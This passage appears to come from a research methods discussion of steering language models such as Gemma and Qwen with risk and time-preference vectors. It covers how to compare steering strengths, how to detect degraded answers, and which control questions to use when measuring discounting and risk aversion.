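Later layers could turn two unrelated pushes into the same change, so a small cosine between the risk and time vectors doesn't prove that the model handles risk and time separately. A large cosine could arise without a shared representation if both sets of answers differ in urgency or optimism. The cosine also depends on the layer and on how the researcher builds the vectors. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths compared their two working vectors, which both came from Gemma's preferences between the same gambles, and found a correlation of −0.63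 at layer 1 and 0.64 at layer 41. Since two vectors for the same trait can differ that much in the early layers, overlap between vectors for different traits is weak evidence of a shared representation unless it holds across neighbouring layers and several ways of building the vectors.

### Steering strength and coherent answers

Equal multiples of two vectors may not steer a model equally strongly. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths used multiples of up to 900 in Gemma, and Mráz and Shenk used multiples of up to 128 in Qwen, but these figures cannot be compared directly because activations differ in size between models and layers. It would be better to match the vectors by their effect on the task each is meant to change. A researcher could increase the multiple of the risk vector until the value of the even gamble falls from $37 to $18, increase that of the short-term vector until the balancing month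 falls from 66 to 54, and then compare their effects on the other tasks.

Each vector needs to be tested at about five strengths in both directions. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) describes a similar test in which a model chose between a stock-market fund and US government bonds as the researchers gradually strengthened internal features linked to risk aversion. This gave smoother changes than asking for risk aversion in the prompt, which also activated unrelated concepts. Testing several strengths lets the researcher plot ln m(t) against ln(100/C) for the guaranteed payments. If steering changes only a curvature that gambles and delays share, the points for each delay will lie on a straight line through the origin. If impatience rises too, the points will rise above that line.

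Strong steering can also damage the model's answers, and the damage may look like a preference. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* handles a similar problem with personality traits by increasing the steering strength only while the text stays fluent. Fluency isn't a sufficient check here, because the answers may be a single letter.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths rescaled the probabilities of the two permitted letters, "A" and "B", to add up to one. If strong steering made the model put 98% of its probability on other words, the remaining 2% would still look like a proper choice after rescaling. Researchers should therefore report the two letters' total probability before rescaling and exclude any steering strength at which it falls sharply.

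The model should still prefer more money to less. At each steering strength, some questions should have an obvious answer, such as $100 today or $90 in a year, and the model should choose to wait more often as the later sum rises. Tak and colleagues found that this did not always happen when they steered models toward sadness. Even with neutral wording, Qwen3-4B and a reasoning version of Olmo 3 often responded weakly or irregularly to a better reward for waiting. A discount rate estimated from such answers means very little, so the unsteered model should pass the same checks first.

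The crossed test should include some questions that involve neither risk nor time. Zhang and colleagues used three trick arithmetic questions, and their generosity vector hardly changed the answers. For the crossed test, the best choice would be delay-free versions of the delay questions, because they need similar arithmetic. If risk steering changes those answers as much as it changes the answers to the delay questions, it has probably affected how the model does the calculation.
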